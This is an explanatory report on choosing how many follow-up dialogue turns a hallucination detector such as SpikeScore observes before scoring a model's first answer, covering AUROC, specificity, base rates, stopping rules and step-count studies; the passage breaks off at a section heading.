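# How many dialogue turns to observe before scoring a language model's answer for hallucination

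## What is being scored, and why the number of turns is a choice

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from everything before it. Sometimes the text is fluent and confident but false, which researchers call a hallucination. Nobody can check every answer by hand, so researchers have built detectors that give an answer a higher score when it looks more likely to be false. Operators can then send the riskiest answers to a person or withhold them. Most detectors examine an answer on its own or compare it with other answers to the same question. A few instead continue the conversation after the answer and measure how the model behaves over the following replies. The operator of such a detector has to choose how many replies to observe before scoring the answer.

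The unit of counting is the turn: one user message and the model's reply to it. The answer under judgment is turn 1.

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Beyond In-Domain Detection* of why later turns can be useful. They gave a model a children's arithmetic problem: Brenda's mother made 14 cookies for 2 guests, and each guest had the same number, so how many did each have? The model answered 5. At turn 10, after a bland request to continue, its answer was still 5, with the explanation that the remaining cookies could go to Brenda. At turn 11, a message asked it to break the problem down. It divided 14 by 2, got 7, and wrote that its explanation about leftovers conflicted with equal shares. At turn 12 it went back to 5. Turn 1 shows only an ordinary wrong answer, and even a reader who stopped at turn 10 would miss the reversal by one turn.

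### What counts as a hallucination

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broad definition of hallucination, which covers any generated content that conflicts with real-world facts or with the user's instructions. Conflicts with real-world facts are failures of factuality, while conflicts with the instructions or the supplied material are failures of faithfulness. For conversations, *DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also labels replies as hallucinations if they contradict earlier turns, go off topic, rely on a context that cannot support an answer, or contain faulty reasoning.

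Testing a detector on thousands of answers requires something narrower, a yes-or-no label for each answer. Deng and colleagues get these labels from a second model, GPT-4o, which receives the question, a reference answer from the dataset and the answer under test. GPT-4o marks the answer as hallucinated if it contradicts or departs from the facts that the reference supports. *HARP* (2025), which presents a detector that reads a model's internal states, uses fixed thresholds instead. It counts an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeds 0.7 on a standard measure, or if its similarity in meaning exceeds 0.5.

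In these experiments, an answer counts as hallucinated if it departs from its reference. This is a reasonable substitute for "false", though a true answer that the reference doesn't support can be mislabeled. The label applies only to the answer at turn 1. Although the model reached 7 at turn 11, its turn 1 answer of 5 is still labeled hallucinated.

A detector in actual use has no reference to consult. Detectors that continue the conversation rely on the model's own behavior, which limits what extra turns can reveal. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) points out that without outside knowledge, any detector can measure only a model's confidence or its consistency with itself, and neither is the same as correctness. Some false answers never change. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which studies models that keep taking in their own output, states that "a locked-in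 hallucination is a stable hallucination". If a model would defend the same error for a hundred turns, observing all of them would not help detect it. Longer observation is meant to catch the other errors, which the model holds loosely enough to contradict.

### From replies to a verdict

A detector that continues the conversation gives each reply a turn score, which is higher when the reply looks more likely to be hallucinated. It then combines the scores from turn 1 to turn K into a single number for the answer. K is the observation window, the subject of this report. The combining rule might be an average or a maximum; Deng and colleagues use one they call SpikeScore, which picks out the most abrupt change in the sequence. The detector flags the answer if the combined number is at or above a threshold.

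Two quite different tasks involve choosing how many turns to observe, and it is easy to accidentally apply a conclusion about one to the other.

The cookie conversation is an induced continuation: the answer already exists, and the detection system sends follow-up messages only to test it. Deng and colleagues draw these messages from a library of stock prompts, and the model generates each new reply from the question, the original answer and all the messages since. These turns would not otherwise happen, so the operator pays extra for each one. The verdict is always about the answer in turn 1, however long the continuation runs.

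In live monitoring, the conversation is real, and its turns arrive whether or not anyone scores them. Nobody knows in advance which reply, if any, will be the first bad one, so a method has to detect whether an error has begun and when. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) set out this task in *DialFork*, a benchmark of service dialogues in which an agent departs from its intended procedure. In their streaming setting, a method sees one turn at a time and must decide after each whether the conversation has gone off track. It outputs the first off-track turn, or "none". They also run the methods on dialogues that never go wrong, to count false alarms.

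*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) defines the same idea precisely for tokens (the small pieces of text a model generates) rather than turns. Let θ be the position of the first hallucinated token, with θ infinite if there is none. Let τ be the position at which the detector raises its alarm, a decision that can depend only on the tokens that have arrived so far. The alarm is false if τ comes before θ, and if τ comes after θ, the detection delay is τ − θ. The same definitions apply to turns.

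In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) applies much the same scheme turn by turn. The monitor averages a quality score over the last W turns, and Şenol sets its threshold on dialogues in which nothing changes. An alarm counts as false if it comes before a scheduled change, and as a detection if it comes within 33 turns after the change. The window of W turns slides forward with the conversation, whereas K always counts from the answer being judged, so advice about one doesn't transfer to the other.

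Suppose a model answers correctly at turn 1 and says something false at turn 30. A detector that flags the conversation at turn 31 has raised a false alarm if the task was to judge the answer at turn 1, but it has caught the error one turn late if the task was to monitor the conversation.

### Counting right and wrong flags

In an invented example, a detector scores 100 answers, of which 20 are hallucinated and 80 are correct. The base rate, which is the share of answers that are hallucinated, is therefore 20%. The detector scores every answer once with a short window and again with a long one, and the longer window adds 0.2 to every score.

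| Score with the short window | Score with the long window | Hallucinated answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 |
| All scores | All scores | 20 | 80 |

With a threshold of 0.5 and the short window, the detector flags 16 of the 20 hallucinated answers, so its sensitivity (the share of hallucinated answers it flags) is 80%. It also flags 12 of the 80 correct answers, so its specificity (the share of correct answers it doesn't flag) is 85%. With the long window and the same threshold, it flags 19 of the 20 hallucinated answers and 40 of the 80 correct ones. Sensitivity rises to 95%, but specificity drops to 50%.

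Most papers in this area report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which would not reflect any of this. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The hallucinated answer scores higher in 1,288 of them and ties in 212, so AUROC is (1,288 + 106) / 1,600, or about 0.87. Adding 0.2 to every score does not change the order of any pair, so AUROC is also about 0.87 with the long window.

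Shire and Kim (2026) raise the general point in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, where the scores shift because a developer has updated the model underneath a safety classifier. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a uniform upward shift leaves it unchanged but pushes harmless items over the threshold. In the table, raising the threshold to 0.7 for the long window restores the old sensitivity and specificity exactly. A threshold is therefore specific to the K at which it was tuned. Real scores won't all move by the same amount, though, so retuning may recover only part of the loss.

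AUROC remains a rough guide even when the threshold is retuned for each K, because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use. *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves*, a paper on prognostic tests in medicine, shows three differently shaped curves that enclose the same area. Two values of K could likewise have the same AUROC but differ in how many hallucinated answers they catch when at most 5% of correct answers may be flagged.

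The base rate matters as soon as somebody has to act on the flags. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the standard formula for the share of flags that are right:

(sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With the short window, 16 of 28 flags are right, or 57%. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 2% of answers are hallucinated, then among 1,000 answers the detector flags 16 of the 20 hallucinated ones and 147 of the 980 correct ones, so about one flag in ten is right. Romero-Brufau and colleagues complained that AUROC hides this problem completely in hospital scores that predict when a patient will deteriorate, which happens roughly 0.02 times per patient-day. The problem applies equally to a chat assistant that is usually right.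 When errors are rare, a small loss of specificity from a longer window can give reviewers far too many correct answers to check.

### What a longer window changes

Observing more turns makes it more likely that a false answer will be revealed as false, as the cookie answer was at turn 11. It also makes it more likely that a correct answer will look false, either because one score is noisy or because of late drift, in which a conversation that began with a correct answer later becomes unstable or false.

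A toy calculation shows how these two effects trade off. Suppose each turn has a 15% chance of exposing a false answer and a 1% chance of making a correct answer look false, and one such turn is enough for a flag. If turns were independent, the detector would flag 1 − 0.85^K of the false answers and 1 − 0.99^K of the correct ones after K turns. That is 80% and 10% at 10 turns, and 96% and 18% at 20 turns. Going on to 40 turns would catch almost all of the remaining 4% of false answers but raise false alarms to 33%. Additional turns therefore become less worthwhile, even though no turn is noisier than another. Real turns are not independent, since each reply builds on the ones before it, so the actual trade-off has to be measured.

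The third effect is on compute. A window of 20 turns requires 19 extra replies per answer, or 1,900 for the 100 answers in the table, and 1,520 of those go to answers that were correct all along. Accuracy figures don't include this compute. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods, ranks them by AUROC and reports running time in a separate analysis. This is sensible for a ranking, but an operator can't judge from the ranking alone whether a small gain in AUROC justifies the extra running time.

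In live monitoring, no extra replies have to be generated, because the user wanted them anyway, although scoring them still takes some work. The drawback of waiting for more turns is that, while the monitor gathers evidence, the user is reading, and perhaps acting on, replies that may already be wrong.

### Fixed windows and stopping rules

In the simplest policy, a fixed window, the operator picks K in advance, generates that many turns for every answer, and compares the final score with the threshold once. A window of 10 would have ended the cookie conversation just before the reversal, and a window of 12 would have included both changes of position. A fixed window is easy to test and uses a predictable amount of compute, but it generates as many turns for an answer that contradicts itself at turn 3 as for one that stays consistent.

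A stopping rule decides after each turn, from the scores so far, whether to stop or go on. In an induced continuation, it can stop because the scores already look bad enough to flag the answer or because they have stayed steady long enough to clear it. It usually also needs a cap, say 20 turns, for answers that do neither. In the cookie conversation, a rule sensitive to reversals could have stopped at turn 11 or 12 and skipped the remaining turns. But such a rule checks the scores many times, and any check can be wrong, so a threshold that works for a single check at turn 20 will generally need resetting for a rule that checks after every turn.

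Live monitoring needs a stopping rule to raise an alarm in time, because the conversation has no agreed length and nobody knows in advance when an error will begin. The operator therefore chooses how much evidence the rule requires before it interrupts, rather than how many turns to observe.

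## Turning a dialogue into one score

SpikeScore, which Deng and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses induced continuations of a dialogue, with a default window of 20 turns. A small classifier scores every reply, and the most abrupt change in the sequence of scores becomes the score for the original answer.

### The follow-up messages

The follow-ups come from a library of 40 stock prompts, made up of eight types (encouraging, analytical, stepwise, exploratory, technical, critical, creative and reflective) at five strengths each. The weakest encouraging prompt is "Great! Continue." The strongest critical prompt is a demand for a rigorous critique that looks for fallacies, biases and unstated premises. No prompt mentions the subject of the question, so the same library works for trivia and algebra. The prompts also supply no new facts, so any change in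 the answer comes from the model itself.

In the early turns, the system moves from weak prompts to strong ones. Deng and colleagues chose this order because a forceful demand for revision might push a model off a correct answer, which would look like the model abandoning a hallucination. Cutting the window from 20 turns to 5 therefore also reduces the pressure on the model, because it drops some of the stronger prompts.

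Even weak prompts can be enough to make a model change its answer. In one of the paper's case dialogues, the model has to name a satirical musical by Kyle Jarrow about L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, first staged in New York in 2003. It wrongly answers *The Book of Mormon*. At turn 3, when prompted to continue, it keeps that answer on the grounds that the show is a satire about a modern religion. At turn 4, when prompted to reflect on what it has said so far, it names the right show, *A Very Merry Unauthorized Children's Scientology Pageant*, and notes that this contradicts its earlier answer. At turn 5, when prompted for the next step, it goes back to *The Book of Mormon*. All three prompts are of the lowest strength, and none of them hints that the answer is wrong.

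A window of 5 turns covers this whole episode. The reversal came at turn 11 in the cookie conversation, and only at turn 17 in another conversation about when to water and feed a cactus.

The choice of prompts also affects when the most abrupt change occurs. Deng and colleagues kept the schedule fixed and varied only the random draw of prompts, using a detector trained on questions about short passages and tested on competition mathematics. For Qwen3-8B, the most abrupt change came most often at turn 7 with one draw and at turn 4 with another. Over six draws, AUROC stayed between 0.740 and 0.763. SpikeScore uses only the size of the change, so a shift in timing doesn't matter as long as the change stays inside the window. The same shift could move the change outside a window of only 5 or 6 turns.

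Instructions to the model can also delay the signal. Deng and colleagues began each conversation by ordering the model to obey the user, stay polite and never point out an error. AUROC fell by less than 0.02 for three of the four models and rose slightly for the fourth. The researchers read the conversations and found that models often stopped following the order after four or five turns, so AUROC might have fallen more over a much shorter window.

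### Scoring each reply

The turn scores come from SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). SAPLMA is a probe, a small classifier that reads a larger model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced it on the hypothesis that a model must track whether a sentence is true to predict what follows. For example, a text is more likely to explain an old misconception after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after a true statement.

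To test the idea, they fed about 6,000 true and false sentences on six topics to a language model, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a small network to tell the two kinds apart. They always tested the network on a topic left out of its training. At the best layer, it classified 71% of sentences correctly for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, accuracy at the best layer was 64%, or 71% after they tuned the threshold on some of those sentences. A turn score is therefore noisy even for a single sentence on its own.

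In SpikeScore, the probe reads the last five layers at the final token of each reply and outputs a turn score between 0 and 1. Deng and colleagues train it on labeled answers from one dataset and apply it to questions from others, which is much harder than staying within one dataset. *OpenHalDet* trains and tests SAPLMA on the same dataset and reports an average AUROC of 0.81 on question answering with the model Llama-3.1-8B. Deng and colleagues report 0.58 for SAPLMA with the same model when it is trained on one dataset and tested on five others. The experiments also use different datasets and labeling, but those differences probably don't explain most of such a large gap. SpikeScore reaches 0.79 in the same cross-dataset test with the same kind of probe.

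A second mismatch grows with the number of turns. The probe is trained on first answers, when the model's context contains only the question, but by turn 20 the context also contains 19 of the model's own replies. Azaria and Mitchell warned that in a longer text, the activations reflect earlier statements, both correct and incorrect, so the probe's score may not depend only on the latest one. They suggested subtracting the activations recorded after the previous statement and training the probe on the differences. SpikeScore takes differences between the probe's scores instead, which doesn't remove the influence of earlier statements. This is a reason to trust individual turn scores less as the conversation gets longer, although the SpikeScore experiments don't measure the probe's accuracy turn by turn.

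SpikeScore can also use turn scores other than SAPLMA's. With Llama-3.1-8B, its average AUROC ranges from 0.72 with perplexity (which is higher when the model assigns its own wording a lower probability) to 0.79 with SAPLMA. Some of the signal in the conversation therefore doesn't depend on the particular probe, though a better probe detects more of it.

### The arithmetic of a spike

Let S(k) be the score of the reply at turn k. SpikeScore is the largest value in the window of

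|S(k+1) − 2S(k) + S(k−1)|

This quantity is the absolute second-order difference. It equals the change from turn k to turn k+1 minus the change from turn k−1 to turn k, with the sign dropped. The calculation needs a turn on each side of turn k, so the shortest window is three turns. The paper's formula starts k at 1, which would require a score for a nonexistent turn 0. In practice k runs from 2 to K − 1, so a window of 20 turns contains 18 differences.

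Suppose a conversation has the invented scores 0.30, 0.35, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.40. The differences, before dropping the sign, are:

- Turn 2: 0.80 − 0.70 + 0.30 = 0.40
- Turn 3: 0.30 − 1.60 + 0.35 = −0.95
- Turn 4: 0.40 − 0.60 + 0.80 = 0.60

The first conversation's SpikeScore is 0.95. A steadier conversation with scores of 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.26 has second differences of 0.01, −0.04 and 0.03, so its SpikeScore is 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag the first answer but not the second.

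Suppose the calm conversation runs for two more turns, with scores of 0.75 and 0.30. After the sixth turn, the newest difference is 0.75 − 0.52 + 0.24 = 0.47, still just under the threshold. After the seventh, it is 0.30 − 1.50 + 0.26 = −0.94. SpikeScore has risen from 0.04 to 0.94, almost the same as in the first conversation, and the detector now flags an answer that it would have cleared two turns earlier. The extra turns have produced a false alarm if the answer was correct, or a correct detection if it was false.

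The rise at the sixth turn produced only half of the final value, and the fall at the seventh produced the rest. Had the score stayed at 0.75 on the seventh turn, SpikeScore would have been 0.49. SpikeScore therefore gives a reversal about twice the weight of a lasting change of the same size. This works well for the conversation about the musical, in which the model switched positions and then switched back, but less well for a single lasting correction. In another of the paper's cases, a reading question in German, the model revises its false answer at turn 4 and keeps the revision. If the turn scores followed the text, that conversation would produce a smaller SpikeScore, even though the first answer was just as wrong.

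SpikeScore also ignores the level of the scores. An answer that gets 0.95 at every turn has a SpikeScore of 0, and so does one that gets 0.05 at every turn. This helps in an unfamiliar subject, where the level may be misleading. If the probe scores every reply on a new subject 0.2 too high, the error cancels in the second-order difference, as does a rise of the same amount each turn. The drawback is that SpikeScore discards the level even when the probe was right about turn 1.

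Deng and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the better transfer. They think instability is a simple pattern, common to many subjects, that a probe learns early in training. Judging a single answer, in their view, depends on features specific to the subject. As evidence, they report an experiment that varied the number of training examples from 10 to 1,000. SpikeScore came close to its best AUROC with a small fraction of the examples, while SAPLMA alone needed far more. This result fits their explanation but doesn't rule out the simpler one, that taking differences cancels constant errors.

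### How the window affects different statistics

SpikeScore is a running maximum. Each new turn adds one more difference and removes none, so the score can only rise or stay the same. If the threshold stays fixed, a detector that flags an answer with a window of 7 turns will also flag it with 20 or 50. A longer window therefore cannot lower sensitivity or raise specificity, whatever the model, dataset or probe. AUROC can rise or fall, depending on whether the new spikes appear mainly in conversations that began with false answers or correct ones.

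Any detector that takes the maximum of several scores is more likely to reach its threshold when there are more scores. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a detector that scores every token of a response and uses the highest score for the whole response. Each extra token gives that detector another chance to reach the threshold, just as each extra turn does when a dialogue is scored by its highest-scoring turn.

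Averages behave differently. The table compares two invented conversations. In the first, every turn scores 0.30 except turn 3, which scores 0.80. In the second, the score starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.01 each turn. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the turn scores divided by their mean.

| Statistic | One spike, 5 turns | One spike, 20 turns | One spike, 50 turns | Slow rise, 5 turns | Slow rise, 20 turns | Slow rise, 50 turns |
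|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| SpikeScore | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The spike, a single unusual turn, changes the mean a lot in a window of 5 turns but hardly at all in a window of 50. A longer window also weakens the spike's effect on the coefficient of variation, but the slow rise increases this statistic too, because it measures the spread of the scores regardless of their order. At 5 turns it is clearly higher for the conversation with the spike, but at 50 turns it is higher for the slowly rising one, making that conversation appear more unstable. A window that works well for one statistic can therefore work poorly for another.

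Whether a score should emphasize spikes, as SpikeScore does, depends on how hallucinations behave. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the coefficient of variation to this field in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, a study of models that write out many reasoning steps before answering. They scored each step by how much the model's predictions shifted across its later layers, which they took as a sign of the depth of its reasoning. In mathematics, science and questions that require combining several facts, these scores varied significantly more in hallucinated reasoning than in truthful reasoning. They calculated the variation only over an initial fraction of the steps, where the scores in their first examples had fluctuated most.

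Deng and colleagues compared the two statistics on the same turn scores. They trained two kinds of probe for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples from CoQA, a dataset of questions about passages, and tested each on 2,000 examples, once from CoQA and once from a mixture of the other datasets. In all four comparisons, the scores of hallucinated and correct answers overlapped less with SpikeScore, and its advantage was greater on the mixture. The paper reports that AUROC also improved, but it shows only plots of the two distributions and no AUROC figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

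The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the coefficient of variation, because it uses the default window of 20 turns, while Sun and colleagues designed the measure for an early portion of the dialogue. In the table, the coefficient for the conversation with the spike falls from 0.50 at 5 turns to 0.34 at 20. A fairer test would use the best window for each statistic.

### A lower bound on separation

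Deng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the AUROC of SpikeScore. Let X be the SpikeScore of a randomly chosen hallucinated answer and Y that of a randomly chosen correct answer. Ignoring ties, AUROC is the probability that X is greater than Y. The bound depends on three ratios:

- δ is the mean of X divided by the mean of Y.
- r is the standard deviation of X divided by the standard deviation of Y.
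- c is the standard deviation of Y divided by the mean of Y. It is also a coefficient of variation, but one taken across correct answers instead of across the turns of one conversation.

If δ is greater than 1, then

AUROC ≥ (δ − 1)² / ((r² + 1)c² + (δ − 1)²)

The proof applies Cantelli's inequality to the gap X − Y. If m is the mean of Y, the gap has mean (δ − 1)m. The two answers are independent draws, so their variances add, and the gap has variance (r² + 1)c²m². By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity with positive mean μ and variance σ² is above zero with probability at least μ² / (σ² + μ²). Substituting the gap's mean and variance cancels m² and gives the bound. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution.

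For Llama-3.1-8B, Deng and colleagues trained the probe on each of six datasets in turn and measured SpikeScore on a mixture of the other five. The mean for hallucinated answers was more than twice the mean for correct ones, the standard deviation was at most 2.5 times as large, and c was at most 0.2. The least favorable values are therefore δ = 2, r = 2.5 and c = 0.2, which give (δ − 1)² = 1 and (r² + 1)c² = 7.25 × 0.04 = 0.29, so AUROC is at least 1 / 1.29, or about 0.775.

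This figure applies to the mixture, not to each dataset in it. When Deng and colleagues tested the same model on each dataset separately and averaged the results, three of the six training datasets gave an AUROC below 0.775, and the lowest was 0.745. This is consistent with the proof, because some datasets in a mixture can be harder than the mixture as a whole.

The figure also applies only to a window of 20 turns, the length at which all three ratios were measured. As the window grows, the mean SpikeScore of each group cannot fall, but the ratio between them can rise or fall. Suppose, for illustration, that late spikes in correct conversations reduced δ to 1.6 and raised c to 0.3, while r stayed at 2.5. The bound would then be 0.36 / (0.6525 + 0.36), or about 0.36, which is below chance and therefore useless as a guarantee.

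The detector might still work reasonably well. If the SpikeScores in both groups followed bell curves with those same ratios, AUROC would be about 0.77, and with the original ratios it would be about 0.97. The bound is low because it has to cover every possible shape of distribution. It therefore can't show whether 10 or 50 turns would be better than 20, so direct measurements of AUROC at different window lengths matter more for choosing K.

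## Measuring how accuracy changes with the number of turns

An operator can find a good window by plotting accuracy against the number of turns observed (K). The plot needs only one batch of long dialogues, but it takes care to read because differences near the top of the curve are often no larger than the noise.

### Cutting long dialogues short

The procedure has six steps:

1. Label each answer at turn 1 as hallucinated or correct, and keep that label whatever happens later.
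2. Continue every dialogue once, up to a cap well beyond any window the operator would want to pay for.
3. Score every reply and store the scores.
4. Pick a K and ignore all scores after turn K.
5. Recompute the trajectory statistic, such as SpikeScore, from the scores that remain.
6. Calculate AUROC, and specificity at a fixed sensitivity, then return to step 4 with the next K.

To fix sensitivity at, for example, 80%, the operator resets the threshold at each K so that the detector flags 80% of the hallucinated answers, then records the specificity. The reset matters especially for SpikeScore, because a longer window can never raise its specificity if the threshold stays the same.

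A long dialogue can be cut to its first K turns and treated as a K-turn dialogue, because each reply depends only on the turns before it and not on how many will follow. This fails if the follow-up messages depend on the planned length. For example, if a system spread its prompts evenly from weak to strong over the whole dialogue, the first 10 turns of a 50-turn run would contain only weak prompts, while a 10-turn run would include strong ones. The schedule of follow-up messages therefore has to be the same for every K.

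Generating a new dialogue for each window of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 turns would require the model to write 265 extra replies per answer. A single 50-turn dialogue requires 49 and covers every shorter window too. The stored scores can also be used to calculate other statistics, so the same dialogues could show which window suits the coefficient of variation.

Cutting one dialogue at both K = 10 and K = 20 also removes a source of noise, because the first 10 turns are identical and only turns 11 to 20 can make a difference. Models choose their words partly at random, so if the operator ran a separate dialogue for each length, some of the difference in AUROC would be luck. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* ran gpt-4o-mini twice from the same prompt for 30 steps, feeding its output back each time, and sorted the final texts into groups by similarity. With nothing changed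 between the two runs, they ended in different groups about 35% of the time. This measures where the text ended up rather than whether an answer was correct, so SpikeScore may vary less.

Every point on the curve should also use the same answers. This is harder with natural conversations because they end at different times. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) plots how well models imitate students at each point in a tutoring session. It cuts the plots off after 15 pairs of turns, which only 17% of its dialogues exceed, because the later averages vary too much. Long sessions may also differ from short ones, for example by having harder problems, so a change late in the curve could just reflect which sessions were left. An induced continuation avoids this because the system can run every dialogue to the cap.

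### The step-count study of SpikeScore

Deng and colleagues followed this procedure for AUROC, though not for specificity. They tested four models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B) on six datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), Belebele (reading comprehension in many languages), CoQA (questions about passages), Math (competition problems) and SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories). In each of the 24 settings (one model on one dataset), they generated dialogues of up to 50 turns, cut them after the first K turns and recomputed AUROC.

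In most settings, AUROC rose quickly and leveled off at around 15 to 20 turns, in several by about 15. Toward the end of the 50 turns there were "mild but noticeable declines", which the researchers attribute to late drift. They chose 20 turns as the default.

This is the most direct evidence available on the choice of K, but it is less precise than 24 settings might suggest. The results appear as four plots, one for each model. Neither the text nor the captions give the AUROC at any particular K or any measure of uncertainty, so readers have to judge by eye how much moving from 10 turns to 20 improves the AUROC. The captions mention a late decline for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B but not for the other two models, and neither they nor the text give the number of curves that declined.

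The 24 curves aren't independent either. They reuse the same six datasets and the same prompt schedule, and the models come from only two families. Each curve also averages results over the five datasets left out of the probe's training, as in the paper's main experiments. The average could level off at 15 to 20 turns even if one test set leveled off at 8 and another at 30. An operator with only one kind of question might need a window much shorter or longer than 20 turns.

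The step-count study and the main results also use the same four models and six datasets, and the paper describes no separate data for choosing K. SpikeScore may therefore have a slight advantage over competing detectors, because its K was chosen on the same data used to compare them. This hardly matters for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, where SpikeScore's average AUROC is about 0.04 higher than that of ICR Probe, its strongest competitor. Choosing between neighboring points on a plateau is unlikely to produce a gap that large. With Llama-3.2-3B, though, SpikeScore averages 0.747 and ICR Probe 0.746, and a lucky choice of K could easily account for the whole lead.

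Some of the paper's other experiments use the default window of 20 turns on datasets or models that played no part in choosing it. On RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers that models write with the help of retrieved documents, SpikeScore reached an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.85 with the four models. Deng and colleagues also tried four other models on the original six datasets, including two trained to stay consistent over many turns, and the average AUROCs were all between 0.74 and 0.75. So a 20-turn window also works on new datasets and models. But Deng and colleagues didn't try any other window in these experiments, and 10 turns might have done just as well.

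### Why an early peak can go with a late plateau

One result in the same paper seems to support a much shorter window. In the experiment with different random draws of prompts, the most common turn for the largest swing was typically between 4 and 7 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It is puzzling that AUROC keeps rising until turn 15 or 20 if the largest swing usually comes that early.

This happens because the most common turn for the largest swing may still account for only a small share of dialogues. Suppose that in 100 dialogues that began with false answers, the largest swing falls on turn 4 in 16 of them, more than on any other turn. By turn 7 it has occurred in 55 dialogues, by turn 12 in 80 and by turn 16 in 92. A window of 8 turns, the shortest that can register a swing at turn 7, would therefore miss the largest swing in 45 of the 100 dialogues. AUROC can keep rising with longer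 windows as long as large swings appear faster in these remaining dialogues than in dialogues that began with correct answers.

The timing of reversals and corrections varies widely across the paper's six case dialogues, one for each dataset. The reversals about the musical and about what GPS has replaced happen over turns 3 to 5, and the correction to the German reading question comes at turn 4. The reversals in the CoQA and cookie dialogues come much later, over turns 10 to 12. The CoQA question asks when a library's Secret Archives were separated from the rest of its collection. At turn 10, the model defends its answer of 2014, the year the library began to put material online. At turn 11, it says the separation happened at the beginning of the 17th century, and at turn 12 it decides that going online also counts as moving and returns to 2014.

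The answer changes even later in the cactus question. Arnold waters his plants every 9 days and feeds them every 60, and did both last Tuesday, so he will next do both on the same day in 180 days. The model answers Saturday and defends that answer at turn 16. At turn 17 it corrects an error in its division by 7 and changes the answer to Sunday, which is right. At turn 18 it changes back to Saturday, on the grounds that practical scheduling could still shift the date. A window of 17 turns would include the correction but not the change back, so it might record only about half the spike.

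The cactus question comes from Math, the dataset on which Deng and colleagues found the early peaks, so even there some reversals take much longer than the typical one. They chose the cases as illustrations, so the share of late reversals among them can't be used to estimate how common late reversals are. The peak-turn figures are also limited because they count every dialogue in the test, including those that began with correct answers. To choose K from peak turns, an operator would need the full distributions for hallucinated and correct answers separately. The AUROC curve combines that information more conveniently.

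### Looking ahead by sentences

An independent study, *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025), supports the more general claim that text written after an answer contains evidence about the answer. It examines text whose source model the detector can't inspect, such as an article on a website. A second model writes sentences that could plausibly come next, then judges whether the original sentence is accurate using those continuations as context. With four sampled one-sentence continuations, average AUROC over six datasets rose from 0.689 to 0.711 for Llama 3.1, from 0.599 to 0.632 for Gemma 3 and from 0.674 to 0.694 for Qwen 2.5.

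The method looks for errors that spread, whereas SpikeScore looks for a model that contradicts itself. In the study's biographies, a false sentence was more likely than a true one to lead to further false sentences. The two patterns can coexist, since a model may build on an error until some message prompts it to reconsider, but success with one is only weak evidence that the other works.

The study also compared two ways to use a fixed amount of generation. With eight sentences to generate, a detector could produce one continuation eight sentences long or eight alternatives for the very next sentence. The study tested every number from 1 to 8 for each approach and averaged the results over the eight settings and the three models.

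| Dataset | AUROC when looking 1 to 8 sentences ahead | AUROC when drawing 1 to 8 samples of the next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| SC-ChatGPT | 0.633 | 0.641 |
| SC-GPT4 | 0.651 | 0.643 |
| SC-LLaMA | 0.649 | 0.635 |
| SC-Vicuna | 0.654 | 0.633 |
| True-False | 0.894 | 0.875 |

Looking further ahead did better on four datasets, worse on SC-ChatGPT and about the same on SelfCheckGPT. The labels in the four SC datasets are rather weak, because a sentence counts as hallucinated if it contradicts another sampled sentence, even though the other sentence might be the false one. True-False has cleaner labels because it consists of plain statements that people checked, and looking further ahead clearly did better on it.

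None of this can confirm a plateau at 15 to 20 turns. The study counts each sentence as a turn, and the model writes all the sentences of a path together, with no user messages in between. Eight such sentences might fit inside one or two replies in a SpikeScore dialogue. Looking further ahead generally helped, as expected on the rising part of the curve, but the study did not look far enough ahead to find where the rise ends.

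It also shows that a longer window can fail because the model writes poor continuations. Qwen 2.5 often produced generic filler such as "Sure!" instead of continuing the text. In one set of tests on SelfCheckGPT, it always returned fewer than half the sentences requested, and in 88% of cases more than half of the returned sentences were duplicates. On a subset of the same dataset, looking further ahead helped the other two models but had no clear benefit for Qwen 2.5. Accuracy improved with distance again when the researchers replaced the generated sentences with those that actually followed in the original text. A flat curve can therefore mean either that later turns contain no more evidence or that the model has stopped writing anything useful. Reading a few dozen of the late replies should be enough to tell which.

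### Telling a real difference from noise

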